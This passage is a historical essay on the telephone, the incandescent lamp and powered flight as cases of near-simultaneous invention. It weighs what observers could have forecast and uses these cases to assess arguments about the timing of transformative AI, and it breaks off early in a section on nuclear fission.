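In the early 1870s, telegraph companies wanted to carry more messages without putting up more wires. Powering the New Era's *Elisha Gray* describes a heated race among many inventors to send several messages over a single wire. Elisha Gray was well placed to compete. According to Hounshell (1981), he patented a telegraph relay in 1867 and used the proceeds to become a partner in a firm that grew into the country's leading maker of electrical apparatus. Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, bought a third of the firm in 1872. Alexander Graham Bell came to the problem from the study of speech. He taught elocution in Boston and tutored deaf children, and the parents of two of his pupils paid for his experiments in return for a share of any profits.

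Both men worked on the harmonic telegraph. Each operator's key sends a current that pulses at its own pitch, and all the currents share one wire. At the far end, each receiver has a metal reed tuned to one pitch. Gray demonstrated his apparatus with musical tones in December 1874, and by 1875 he had a working multiple telegraph.

In principle, transmitting speech was a small further step, because a vowel is also a mixture of tones. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had built an apparatus that produced artificial vowel sounds, and Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, quotes Bell's testimony that knowing of it "incited" him to make similar experiments. But a harmonic telegraph only switches tones on and off, and to carry a voice the current has to rise and fall continuously with the air pressure of the sound.

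Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher, had come close fifteen years earlier. By October 1861 he had a working instrument in which sound moved a membrane that opened and closed an electrical contact. Opening and closing a contact reproduces the pitch of a note but loses most of the variation in strength that distinguishes one vowel from another. With careful adjustment the instrument could carry some words, probably because the contact then stayed closed and only its resistance changed, but users found this hard to repeat. An observer who took this near-success as a sign that a dependable telephone was close would have waited until 1876 for one.

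Reis already had batteries, electromagnets and membranes. He mainly lacked a clear idea of what the current had to do. A forecaster can hardly list a missing idea as a prerequisite, because anyone who can name it has already solved much of the problem.

### What Bell and Gray filed

By the autumn of 1875 Bell had an instrument in which the voice moved a piece of iron near a coil, inducing a varying current. According to Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, the current was too small to produce more than muffled sounds. Bell wrote up the idea anyway, and his lawyer filed a patent application on 14 February 1876. Bell called the invention an improvement in telegraphy. His claim covered using any instrument to send vocal sounds by electrical undulations "similar in form" to the vibrations of the air.

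On the same day, Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that entitled an inventor to be told of any rival application. In the caveat, now catalogued as *Exhibit 2*, Gray wrote that his object was to let people far apart hold actual conversations. In his design, the voice moves a rod that dips into a liquid. The deeper the rod goes, the lower the resistance and the stronger the current. Gray had drawn this design in his notebook three days earlier but had not built it.

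When they filed, neither Bell nor Gray had sent an intelligible sentence. The patent office granted Bell's patent on 7 March, and three days later he and his assistant Thomas Watson sent clear speech. The famous coincidence was therefore between two written descriptions rather than two working telephones. According to Invention & Technology, the shared filing date also owed much to chance, because Bell's application had been delayed and Gray added his caveat while in Washington to file other papers.

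Historians still argue about whether Bell took something from Gray. The liquid transmitter that Bell got to work on 10 March was much like the one in Gray's caveat. Bell had visited the patent examiner on 26 February, and the examiner told him that the caveat involved a liquid transmitter. Bell's accusers also believe that he added a passage on variable resistance to his application after learning of Gray's design.

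Bell's defenders reply that the passage describes a wire dipping into mercury "or other liquid", which they do not find in Gray's caveat. American Heritage adds that Bell had received a patent in 1875 for a primitive fax machine with liquid transmitters. Bell also went back to electromagnetic transmitters afterwards and never used Gray's design in public. The patent office later decided that Gray had been the first to conceive and disclose the variable-resistance transmitter, but had lost his right to it by doing nothing to complete it until others had shown it was useful.

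Bell had both the electromagnetic instrument and the idea of a continuously varying current before Gray wrote his caveat, so his telephone probably didn't depend on copying Gray, though the date he first transmitted a clear sentence may have. Even if Bell copied nothing, the two men weren't very independent. Both had begun working on speech transmission after trying to solve the same telegraph problem, and they had known each other as rivals since 1874. Their near-simultaneous inventions are therefore weaker evidence that the telephone was due than if they had worked in isolation.

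An observer who counted teams in 1875 would have found many working on the multiple telegraph and correctly concluded that it was near. The telephone came out of that work almost as a by-product, and even people close to it saw little value in it. *Progression of the Inevitable* reports that Gray's own attorney advised him to drop his claim because the telephone "was not worth serious attention".

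### Incandescent lamps before Edison and Swan

An incandescent lamp passes a current through a poor conductor until it is hot enough to glow. Humphry Davy did this with a strip of platinum at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Most of the 23 inventors whom Friedel and Israel list before Edison used platinum or carbon. Platinum survives in air, but it was expensive and has to run close to its melting point to give a useful light. Carbon withstands much higher temperatures but burns in air, so inventors had to remove the air around it.

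John Starr, a young American, patented a lamp of this kind in Britain in 1845. Joseph Swan, a chemist in Newcastle, made strips of carbonized paper glow around 1860, but his vacuum was poor and his batteries weak, and he put the work aside for more than a decade. Katznelson and Howells, in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent*, list the earlier lamps that an American court considered when it ruled on Edison's patent in 1891. The lamps were Starr's, the Roberts lamp of 1852, those of Lodyguine, Konn and others between 1872 and 1876, Bouliguine's of 1877, and one that William Sawyer and Albon Man made in New York in 1878.

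All of these inventors made lamps that produced light. The lamps failed because they burned out within hours, the current cost too much, or the wiring was too expensive for more than a few lamps.

### Vacuum, filament, resistance and copper

The piston pumps of the 1840s and 1850s left enough air in a bulb to quickly destroy a thin piece of carbon. In 1865 the chemist Hermann Sprengel described a pump in which falling drops of mercury trap the remaining air and carry it away. Experimenters improved it, and by the mid-1870s a well-equipped laboratory could produce a vacuum good enough for a lamp. Swan then returned to the problem with Charles Stearn, who was skilled with the new pumps, and showed a carbon lamp in Newcastle in the winter of 1878–79. Edison began using mercury pumps in 1879, at first to protect platinum. The first constraint, the poor vacuum, had therefore started to ease about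 fourteen years before the lamp arrived.

Katznelson and Howells help explain why other lamp makers were slow to use a near-perfect vacuum. Most of them closed their globes with stoppers and used thick carbon rods, which worked to some extent even in a poor vacuum or open air, so a better vacuum hardly seemed necessary. Edison needed one because he wanted a very thin filament, which he chose because of the price of copper.

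Suppose a supplier connects *N* lamps side by side to the same pair of mains, so that customers can switch each one on and off separately. Each lamp has resistance *R* and draws a current *I*, and the mains have resistance *w*. The lamps use *NI*²*R* of power and the mains waste (*NI*)²*w* as heat. The power wasted for each unit that reaches the lamps is therefore

(*NI*)²*w* / (*NI*²*R*) = *Nw* / *R*

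Adding lamps to the mains increases the waste unless the supplier lowers *w* with thicker copper or raises *R* by changing the lamp. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes at 10 volts. A 100-ohm lamp of the same power draws 1 ampere at 100 volts, and its mains need only a hundredth of the copper for the same percentage loss.

Resistance increases with a conductor's length and decreases with its cross-section, so a compact lamp of high resistance needs a very thin filament. The 1891 court described one made from a thread, or a wire seven thousandths of an inch thick (about 0.18 millimetres), that became even thinner when carbonized. Carbon that thin survives only in a near-perfect vacuum. The vacuum lasts only if the bulb is a single piece of glass with the wires sealed through it, because stoppers leak. Katznelson and Howells add that the lamp's small current made the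 joint between the carbon and the wires much less troublesome.

Edison filed his patent on a high-resistance carbon lamp on 4 November 1879. Katznelson and Howells write that his lamps lasted about 1,000 hours, roughly a hundred times as long as any earlier lamp. The figure must describe improved versions, since his first successful carbon thread had burned for little more than half a day that October. Still, Sawyer admitted in 1881 that many of his own lamps had failed within a few hours.

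Swan's lamp of 1878–79 had a good vacuum, but its carbon was a fairly thick rod with low resistance, and he switched to thin filaments only later. Swan and Edison therefore count as a multiple if the invention is defined as a carbon lamp in a good vacuum, but if it is defined as a lamp that a central station can supply cheaply, Edison was ahead and Swan was a near-success.

### What an observer could have concluded

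The table shows how long it took to get from each of three dates to Edison's carbon lamp of 1879 and to the 1882 opening of Pearl Street, his first permanent central station in New York.

| Year | Visible work | Still missing | Years to the lamp | Years to the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | Starr's patent and earlier platinum lamps | Good pumps, cheap current, a thin high-resistance filament | 34 | 37 |
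| 1860 | Roberts's lamp, Swan's paper strips and others | The same three things | 19 | 22 |
| 1878 | Swan, Sawyer and Man, Edison, and recent Russian lamps | The filament, sealed in an all-glass bulb | 1 | 4 |

Between 1845 and 1860 more people tried to make an electric lamp, on both sides of the Atlantic, but none of the three missing things arrived. Additional inventors didn't bring the lamp closer while they all depended on the same pumps and batteries. An observer in 1845 could have reasoned that carbon in a vacuum gives a bright light, that somebody had just patented such a lamp, and that only its short life remained to be fixed. By 1860 the additional attempts would have seemed to strengthen that case.

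By 1878 an observer had good reason to think the electric lamp was near, mostly because of advances outside the lamp trade. Practical generators, available from the 1870s, had replaced batteries as a source of current, and physics laboratories were using mercury pumps. Someone who tracked pumps and generators would have noticed these advances around 1875.

The number of inventors also seems to have risen. The court's list has two lamps from the 25 years before 1870 and at least four by Edison's rivals between 1872 and 1878. A sudden rise in the number of teams may be a better sign that a technology is close than a high number, but the list is weak evidence of such a rise, because lawyers assembled it to test a patent and it leaves out several lamps of the 1840s and 1850s that Friedel and Israel include.

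Experts in 1878 and 1879 disagreed widely about when a practical electric lamp would arrive. Edison told reporters in September 1878 that he had solved the problem and would have a light ready within weeks. He hadn't solved it, and he later hired the physicist Francis Upton to help (IPBiz, *If we can't agree on Edison's light bulb in 2017*, 2017). The carbon lamp took him another thirteen months and the power station four years. William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, called dividing electric light among many small lamps an *ignis fatuus*, a light that leads travellers astray. Both men knew how many people were working on the problem.

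Most of the rivals who seemed closest to Edison were not about to make the same lamp. Katznelson and Howells found that in the two years after Edison received his patent, Sawyer, Man and several others applied for patents on devices needed only for thick carbon rods, such as mechanisms to feed or replace the rod. Sawyer still insisted that a lamp's resistance should be as low as possible. An observer in 1878 would have counted him among the leaders, but a better vacuum pump alone would not have enabled him to make a lamp that a central station could afford to power.

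### Lemley's argument and the replies

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, uses the telephone and the electric lamp to argue that the lone inventor is largely a myth. The 2011 draft of his article reviews 33 inventions and concludes that the overwhelming majority of inventions, including the most important ones, were each developed by separate teams working independently at roughly the same time. He disputes the legal theory that patents reward ideas nobody else would have had. He suggests that patents may instead be useful because they start races, and inventors work faster when they fear losing.

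Lemley gives several reasons why inventions should coincide. Many people respond to the same consumer demand. A binding constraint may ease suddenly, as when batteries become much cheaper. Inventors also build in small steps on shared knowledge, and the laws of physics limit how a device can work. Only the easing of a constraint does much to explain timing, since demand for better light was as strong in 1845 as in 1878 and the laws of physics were the same.

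His general evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites Ogburn and Thomas as evidence that singletons are rare, even though Allport had pointed out a gap in their list. He also cites his own research with Christopher Cotropia, which found that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. That figure covers only the people whom patent owners sue, and it doesn't establish how many inventions have a second inventor or whether the second came within a year or within fifteen.

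In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson say that nobody had an invention simultaneous with Edison's. They say Lemley cites an 1895 Supreme Court case for the claim that Sawyer and Man invented the bulb, but doesn't mention that the court ruled against their patent. They also treat the small number of patent interferences as proof that simultaneous invention is extremely rare, though that number is only a minimum for how often it happens.

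Lemley replies (*Lemley Responds*, 2011) that his critics examined only four of the 33 cases, did not challenge the telephone and ignored Swan. He defends his thesis as a claim that major inventions are often cases of "sequential improvement or simultaneous invention". Howells and Katznelson object in a rejoinder (IPWatchdog, 2011) that the word "sequential" does not appear in the original article. They also argue that the failure of all four cases should discredit the other 29, but this does not follow because they chose the four themselves.

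Their objection to "sequential" is more damaging, at least for anyone using the article to judge timing. When several teams finish the same thing at once, something has probably just made it possible. But a series of improvements can run for eighty years with people working on every step, and their presence at any point doesn't show that the end is near. Lemley's broader wording covers both patterns, so a reader cannot tell from it how many of the 33 cases would have given a forecaster any warning.

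The critics were right about the lamp's technology. Lemley's draft credited Edison with a bamboo filament and better manufacturing, and stated that modern bulbs work on Sawyer and Man's principle. As IPBiz points out, Edison's basic patent doesn't mention bamboo, which he had not yet tried when he applied. The version Lemley published in 2012, quoted in the same post, credits Edison with higher resistance and a better vacuum seal, and says that modern bulbs use the high-resistance principle. It still wrongly describes the benefit as more light from the power that reaches the bulb. How much light a bulb gives for that power depends mainly on how hot the filament is, and the saving from high resistance is in the mains.

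Shaver (2012), in *Illuminating Innovation*, studied the lamp in more detail and found that Lemley's account of a race fit it well. In a passage that IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) quotes, she argues that Howells and Katznelson relied too much on patent claims and court opinions, which repeat a story that Edison prepared for litigation. The warning is reasonable, but the main technical facts do not depend on Edison's account. The admission about Sawyer's lamps came from Sawyer himself, and the owners of the Sawyer and Man patent conceded before the Supreme Court that its lamp lacked high resistance and had never been a commercial success. Even IPWatchdog's *Thomas Edison and the Consumer Welfare Benefits of Patent Enforcement* (2021), which defends the patent, accepts that Edison did not invent the electric lamp and credits him with opening up commercial lighting.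 Much of the disagreement is about which of these achievements should be called an "invention".

The telephone fits Lemley's thesis better, although he overstates it. He says the rivalry between Bell and Gray ended in the Supreme Court, but Bell's opponents in the *Telephone Cases* of 1888 were the physicist Amos Dolbear and several competing companies. Bell's side won four to three. The dissenters thought that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had made a telephone before Bell. If they were right, there was a working telephone that no observer of the telegraph industry would have counted.

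Patents can also draw teams to a problem for reasons unrelated to how close an invention is. Katznelson and Howells traced 392 American lamp patents filed between 1830 and 1899, and found that applications surged after Edison sued a rival in 1886 and again after the courts upheld his patent in 1891 and 1892. Many of the later applicants were looking for lamps that fell outside his claims. Katznelson and Howells found no other event that could explain the surges, though the market for electric light was growing quickly at the time. Some of the strongest signs of parallel effort in the patent filings therefore appeared more than ten years after the incandescent lamp had arrived.

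## Powered flight, 1890 to 1908

By 1900, engineers in France, Britain, Germany and the United States had spent large sums on flying machines, and two of the best glider pilots had died in crashes. Anyone who took these parallel efforts as a sign that powered flight was near would have been right, but most observers drew the opposite conclusion. Wise Quotes' *Orville Wright Quotes* attributes to Orville Wright the complaint that failed inventors had discredited the subject until the public thought flying as impossible as perpetual motion. According to Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, his brother Wilbur testified in 1909 that people had made human flight "the standard of impossibility".

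### Who was trying, and who read whom

The French engineer Clément Ader built a steam-powered monoplane with bat-like wings. On 9 October 1890 it rose about 20 centimetres and travelled some 50 metres, with no useful steering. The French army paid for a larger version, which failed its trials in 1897. In England, Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, ran a 3.6-tonne steam biplane along a railway track with guard rails to stop it from rising far. In July 1894 it lifted hard enough to break the guard rails, and Maxim shut off the steam.

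Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896, when a fall killed him. Octave Chanute, a retired railway engineer in Chicago, published a survey of nearly everyone who had tried to fly, and in 1896 he tested gliders on the shore of Lake Michigan. That year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-powered models for a kilometre or more. The War Department then gave him $50,000 for a machine that could carry a man. He launched it by catapult over the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and both times it fell straight into the river, as Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take* recounts.

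Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, flew four times near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest flight lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for 39 minutes and cover about 39 kilometres. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian in Paris already famous for his airships, flew an airplane 60 metres in October 1906 and 220 metres that November. In January 1908, Henri Farman became the first person to fly a full circle of a kilometre in Europe.

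These teams weren't very independent. According to *Time*, the Wrights read about flight in the mid-1890s and made their first kites with movable wingtips in 1899, when Wilbur also wrote to the Smithsonian for its papers on the subject. He began his first letter to Chanute, in May 1900, by saying that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). Chanute became their adviser and visited their camp. When Chanute died, Wilbur wrote that the whole history of progress in flying would have been different without him.

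Information then travelled back to Europe when Chanute described the Wrights' gliders to the Aéro-Club de France in the spring of 1903, and French experimenters built copies. Santos-Dumont took the shape of his wings from the box kites of Lawrence Hargrave in Australia. The French flights of 1906 therefore can't show how soon somebody would have flown without the Wrights. Ader and Maxim worked more independently, and neither flew under control.

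An outsider would also have had trouble identifying the leaders. The engineer and broadcaster John Lienhard looked through an aeronautics journal from January 1903 and found coverage of new airships in Paris and a hand-powered flying craft that could never have worked. The journal did not cover the Wrights, who flew later that year.

### Lift, power and control

A flying machine needs wings that can lift its weight, an engine that can overcome drag, and some means for the pilot to balance and steer. A short calculation connects the first two requirements. In level flight the thrust equals the drag, and the drag equals the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio (*L*/*D*), a measure of aerodynamic quality. If the machine has mass *m* and flies at speed *v*, and its propellers turn a fraction *η* of the engine's power into useful work, the power *P* it needs per kilogram is

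*P* / *m* = *g* *v* / (*η* × *L*/*D*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With round figures close to those of the Wrights' 1903 machine (13 metres per second, propellers 75 percent efficient, a lift-to-drag ratio of 6), the answer is about 28 watts per kilogram. Halving the lift-to-drag ratio doubles the requirement to 57 watts. A designer can thus make up for poor wings with a stronger engine, or for a weak engine with better wings.

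The table applies the same measure to five machines, using rounded historical figures for engine power and loaded mass.

| Machine | Engine power | Loaded mass | Watts per kilogram | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ader, 1890 | 20 hp | 300 kg | 50 | Hop of about 50 metres |
| Maxim, 1894 | 360 hp | 3,600 kg | 75 | Lifted against its guard rails |
| Langley, 1903 | 52 hp | 340 kg | 114 | Fell into the river twice |
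| Wrights, 1903 | 12 hp | 340 kg | 26 | Controlled flight of 59 seconds |
| Santos-Dumont, 1906 | 50 hp | 300 kg | 124 | 220 metres in a nearly straight line |

The Wrights' machine had by far the least power for its weight. Langley's weighed about the same and had more than four times the power. The figures make the two steam machines look better than they were, because they probably couldn't have carried enough water and fuel for a long flight, but both had enough power to leave the ground.

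Ader and Maxim had solved power, but had solved lift only well enough for a hop. Lilienthal had solved lift for gliding, but he balanced by swinging his body, which works only while the pilot's weight is a large part of the total. Chanute contributed a light biplane structure, braced like a railway bridge, and hoped to make gliders balance themselves. Langley had solved lift and power in his models, but his full-size machine was structurally weak and gave the pilot almost no way to correct a roll.

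Other experimenters had tried to make balance automatic. Some hung the weight far below the wings, which made the machine swing like a pendulum. Others set the wings in a shallow V, which helps in calm air. The Wrights had the pilot control balance by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. Wikipedia's *Wright brothers* (2007) quotes Wilbur's 1900 letter to Chanute: "It is possible to fly without motors, but not without knowledge and skill." Wilbur added that people could more reasonably hope to equal birds in knowledge than in machinery.

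In 1901 the Wright brothers found that their glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, and that it sometimes turned the wrong way when they twisted the wings. They built a wind tunnel that autumn and measured about 200 small wing shapes. In 1902 they added a movable rudder, which fixed the turning problem, and made hundreds of glides under full control. They turned to the engine last, and because no manufacturer would supply a suitable one, their mechanic, Charles Taylor, built it in about six weeks.

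### Forecasts before and after Kitty Hawk

Wilbur Wright made the best-known wrong forecast. He told the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908 that in 1901 he had said to Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years" (Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*). In another account, quoted by Mississippi State University, he predicted that men would fly some day, but "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the words as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so the first two versions roughly agree, and the thousand years looks like a later exaggeration. All three are recollections, and Wilbur was accepting a gold medal for flying when he gave the 1908 account, so he had some reason to exaggerate the contrast between his forecast and what he achieved.

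Even so, Wilbur probably was gloomy that August, and he had better information than almost anyone alive. The brothers had just made glides of up to 389 feet, but he had also learned that the lift tables were unreliable, which meant that he knew less than he had thought. O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not* quotes Fred Kelly's biography, which says that Orville long afterward called this discovery encouraging, because it meant that flight needed more knowledge and wasn't impossible. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cites Wilbur's remark to argue that even the people about to succeed may get no warning. H. G. Wells, with no inside knowledge, wrote in 1901 that a successful airplane would very probably fly before 1950, which is almost the same date as Wilbur's.

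Langley's forecast was much better. In 1897, after his models had flown, he wrote that the "universal highway overhead" would soon open. He was right about the timing, but he was relying on models that had flown in calm air with nobody on board, and his own full-size machine failed.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued from physics in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 that a machine able to carry one man wherever he liked would require a new metal or a new force. He returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights flew. In his most quoted sentence, which he also printed in a 1906 book of essays, he denied that any combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded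 readers of it after Harry Atwood flew between those cities in 1911.

Newcomb's main argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Each square metre of wing must then carry twice the load, so the machine has to fly about 41 percent faster and, by the formula above, needs about 41 percent more power per kilogram. Newcomb was right that flight gets harder with size, but the penalty is modest, and by 1903 Langley's engineer had an engine with several times the power that an efficient machine needed. Newcomb could also have read about the Wrights' gliders, since Wilbur had described them in a 1901 lecture to a society of Chicago engineers, which the society had printed.

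The *New York Times* editorial "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's first crash. Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. He concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a machine that really flew in "from one million to ten million years". The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*. The writer meant his figure more as mockery than calculation, but he did treat one public failure as evidence about the whole field. Although the crash revealed a good deal about Langley's launching gear and structure, it showed almost nothing about what the Wrights could do.

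The Wright brothers' success did little to change opinion at first. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many of their acquaintances were too embarrassed to mention the reported flight, and people who had read scientists like Newcomb saw no reason to trust two bicycle repairmen. Most people first saw a Wright airplane in 1908, when Wilbur flew in France and Orville at Fort Myer, Virginia (Air & Space Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*). For more than four years after the first flight, a well-read observer could still have been predicting when powered flight would arrive.

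### Dating flight by the engine

People now make the editorial writer's argument from evolution about artificial intelligence. They point out that the human brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood, and that evolution took an immense time to produce it. They conclude that transformative AI (AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did) must be far off. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), uses flight to attack this conclusion and to suggest a better way of forecasting.

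Kokotajlo imagines two people in the late 1800s, Shorty and Longs. Shorty says that the key variables for a flying machine are the power and weight of its engine. Once engines deliver more power per kilogram than bird muscle, he argues, a flying machine should follow within a few years. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or how they steer, and that evolution needed countless generations to produce flight. In the AI version, Shorty's key variables are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. His milestone is enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo estimated that the biggest network at the time of writing was a thousandth the size of a human brain.

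Kokotajlo then compares the power-to-weight ratios of engines and bird muscle. He says he began writing with only a hunch that this ratio was the key variable. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found its ratio close to that of bird muscle. During the second draft, he hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows engines improving over the decades and flight arriving at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that the engine determined the decade in which the airplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

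Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find power or weight for many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engines' true power-to-weight ratios are somewhat higher. The line for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thinks that the sources would have mentioned an outstanding engine, and that doubling or halving the bird figure would barely change the graph. He adds that human muscle produces only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, so the engines of the first airplanes may have been the first to beat pedalling by a wide margin.

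Besides pointing to the graph, he argues that extra power makes the design problem easier, because a designer with a very strong engine can use cruder wings. Extra power widens the range of designs that work, though it would not make a hopeless design such as Leonardo da Vinci's fly. He argues that computing power should help AI in the same way, and that researchers can also use it to search for better designs.

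He also explains why forecasters could learn so little from the mysteries of birds. Evolution tends to produce intricate, efficient animals even where a simple, wasteful machine would serve human purposes, since a bird that burned as much energy as an airplane would starve. Birds would have looked just as mysterious whether flight was five years away or five hundred, so the likelihood ratio for their complexity is about one. The first airplane evidently flew despite being much less efficient than its successors. AI Impacts estimates that the 1903 Wright machine moved 0.02 to 0.06 kilograms one metre per joule of energy, and that the later Model B did about twice as well.

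Kokotajlo accepts one form of the pessimistic argument, which requires showing that transformative AI needs some particular property of the brain and that engineers won't find it soon after the key variables are in place. His example is learning from as little data as people do. He finds that version plausible but not convincing, and suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or flight control.

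### Whether the engine was the binding constraint

Forecasters would gain a lot if Kokotajlo were right, because they can weigh and test an engine, whereas opinions about flight in 1901 ranged from "soon" to "never". One critic has objected that his result is a retrodiction, and that not looking up the data first doesn't make it a prediction. The objection is strong, because Kokotajlo knew that flight came in 1903, and writers have named the light engine as a prerequisite since at least Ogburn in 1922. Many other quantities, such as the strength of steel wire or the number of wind tunnels, were also improving in those years, and nobody graphs the ones that fail to match.

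People singled out the engine at the time as well as in hindsight. Maxim considered the motor the chief problem, which is why he built such a powerful one. Langley concluded in 1891 that existing engines were already strong enough for mechanical flight. A forecaster who followed these two leading experimenters and tracked power-to-weight would have expected success in the early 1890s, about ten years too early.

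The table of machines also suggests that power was not the binding constraint (the one missing prerequisite holding the invention back). If it had been, the machines with the most power per kilogram should have flown first. The Wrights' machine had about half the power per kilogram of Ader's thirteen years earlier, yet it was the one that flew under control. Better wings reduced the power the Wrights needed, and controls let them use the power they had.

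In later exchanges with readers, Kokotajlo said that control would have looked like a major obstacle in advance, but that inventors solved it only once the other variables were in place, and then very quickly. The sequence at Kitty Hawk doesn't fit this account, because the Wrights had full control of a glider in 1902, before they had any engine, and their method didn't depend on one. They could leave the engine until last because car makers had spent the previous decade learning to build light petrol engines, and by 1902 a good mechanic could make one in a few weeks.

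Gliders are also a problem for the argument that the engine set the date of flight. They get their power from gravity and the wind, so the lack of an engine can't explain why nobody worked out lift and control decades earlier. The Wrights achieved controlled human flight without a motor in 1902. The engine does matter for Kokotajlo's standard, which is a machine that takes off and stays up on its own power. It may also have set the date indirectly, if few able people would bother with gliders until a usable engine was in sight.

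Kokotajlo's narrower claim, about the decade, is better supported. No amount of skill would have produced powered flight in 1850, because there was no light engine. Once light engines existed, several groups were trying to fly, and French teams left the ground within three years of the Wrights despite much poorer control. If the Wrights had never worked on flight, someone else would probably have managed useful flights by about 1915. The measure is most useful for setting an earliest date, since it rules out the years before engines were good enough but is a weaker guide to how long the remaining work will take.

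The critic who called the result a retrodiction also put the match with bird muscle off by a factor of ten, to which a defender replied that such accuracy would still beat any other method of forecasting transformative AI. How much a factor of ten matters depends on how fast the measure is improving. If it doubles every *T* years, misjudging the threshold by a factor *k* shifts the forecast by

*T* × log₂ *k*

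years. With a doubling every ten years, a factor of ten is worth about 33 years. With a doubling every year, it is worth a little over three.

Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence and asked for a study of other cases in which engineers tried to match something animals or plants do. Readers suggested comparing cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. He allowed that other cases, perhaps fusion, could point the other way. One reader noted that more of a key variable does not clearly make up for missing knowledge in every field, citing self-replicating microscopic robots. Kokotajlo replied that he firmly believed in this kind of substitution only for AI, where researchers can use extra computing power to search for the missing ideas.

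He also had to withdraw his sketch of what a very strong engine would allow. It showed a simple U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright, but a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilize such a craft. Nineteenth-century experimenters had made much the same mistake when they hung the weight below the wings. He later wrote that the embarrassment made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that important insights about AI are still missing.

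### Airplanes and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue for a much longer wait. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020) compares AI research since 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to the engine that made powered flight possible. In this analogy, AI has already passed the milestone that Kokotajlo's Shorty was waiting for. Brooks expects the result to change the world as airplanes did, in ways nobody can guess yet. He also expects deep learning to look as quaint one day as a 1910 airplane, which only a daredevil would fly.

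Brooks, however, compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. No improvement to an airplane will get it there, because a rocket works on different principles. No one knows how hard human-level intelligence will be to reach, either. At a fixed density, a planet's surface gravity grows in proportion to its diameter, and Brooks notes that chemical rockets might not reach orbit from an Earth twice as wide. The rocket equation supports his point. A rocket that must gain a speed Δ*v*, with exhaust leaving at speed *u*, has to weigh e^(Δ*v*/*u*) times as much at launch as when its fuel is gone. For a good chemical rocket leaving the real Earth, the ratio is about 8.5. Doubling the diameter roughly doubles the speed needed and squares the ratio, to about 72. For an Earth four times as wide, the ratio would be about 5,000. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have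 argued convincingly either way about whether a chemical rocket could reach the Moon.

Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. In surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. His analogy explains that position clearly but offers little support for it, because it assumes the disputed point that human-level intelligence needs different principles. A reader of his essay objected that there is only empty space between the airplane and the Moon, whereas AI researchers should find many useful partial results on the way to human-level intelligence. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists gradually made them, starting with the simpler ones.

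## Nuclear fission and the chain reaction, 1932 to 1942

Between 1934 and 1938, scientists in several leading laboratories were splitting uranium atoms, the process behind every nuclear power station. Unlike the people who tried to fly in the 1890s, they did not recognize what they were doing. They thought they were making new elements until two Berlin chemists discovered the mistake in December 1938. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In this case, nearness means the time left until that reactor ran, since a power station and a bomb each took years of further work.

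### Moonshine and a secret patent

Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold enormous energy, because radioactive elements release it slowly, at a rate nobody could change. In 1932 two results from Ernest Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge raised hopes of releasing it on demand. James Chadwick identified the neutron, which nuclei do not repel because it has no electric charge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that split lithium nuclei in two by firing protons at them.

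In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports the figures he gave in a later lecture. A lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts when a proton split it, but only about one proton in 100 million did so. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters got back about one six-millionth of the energy they put into the beam.

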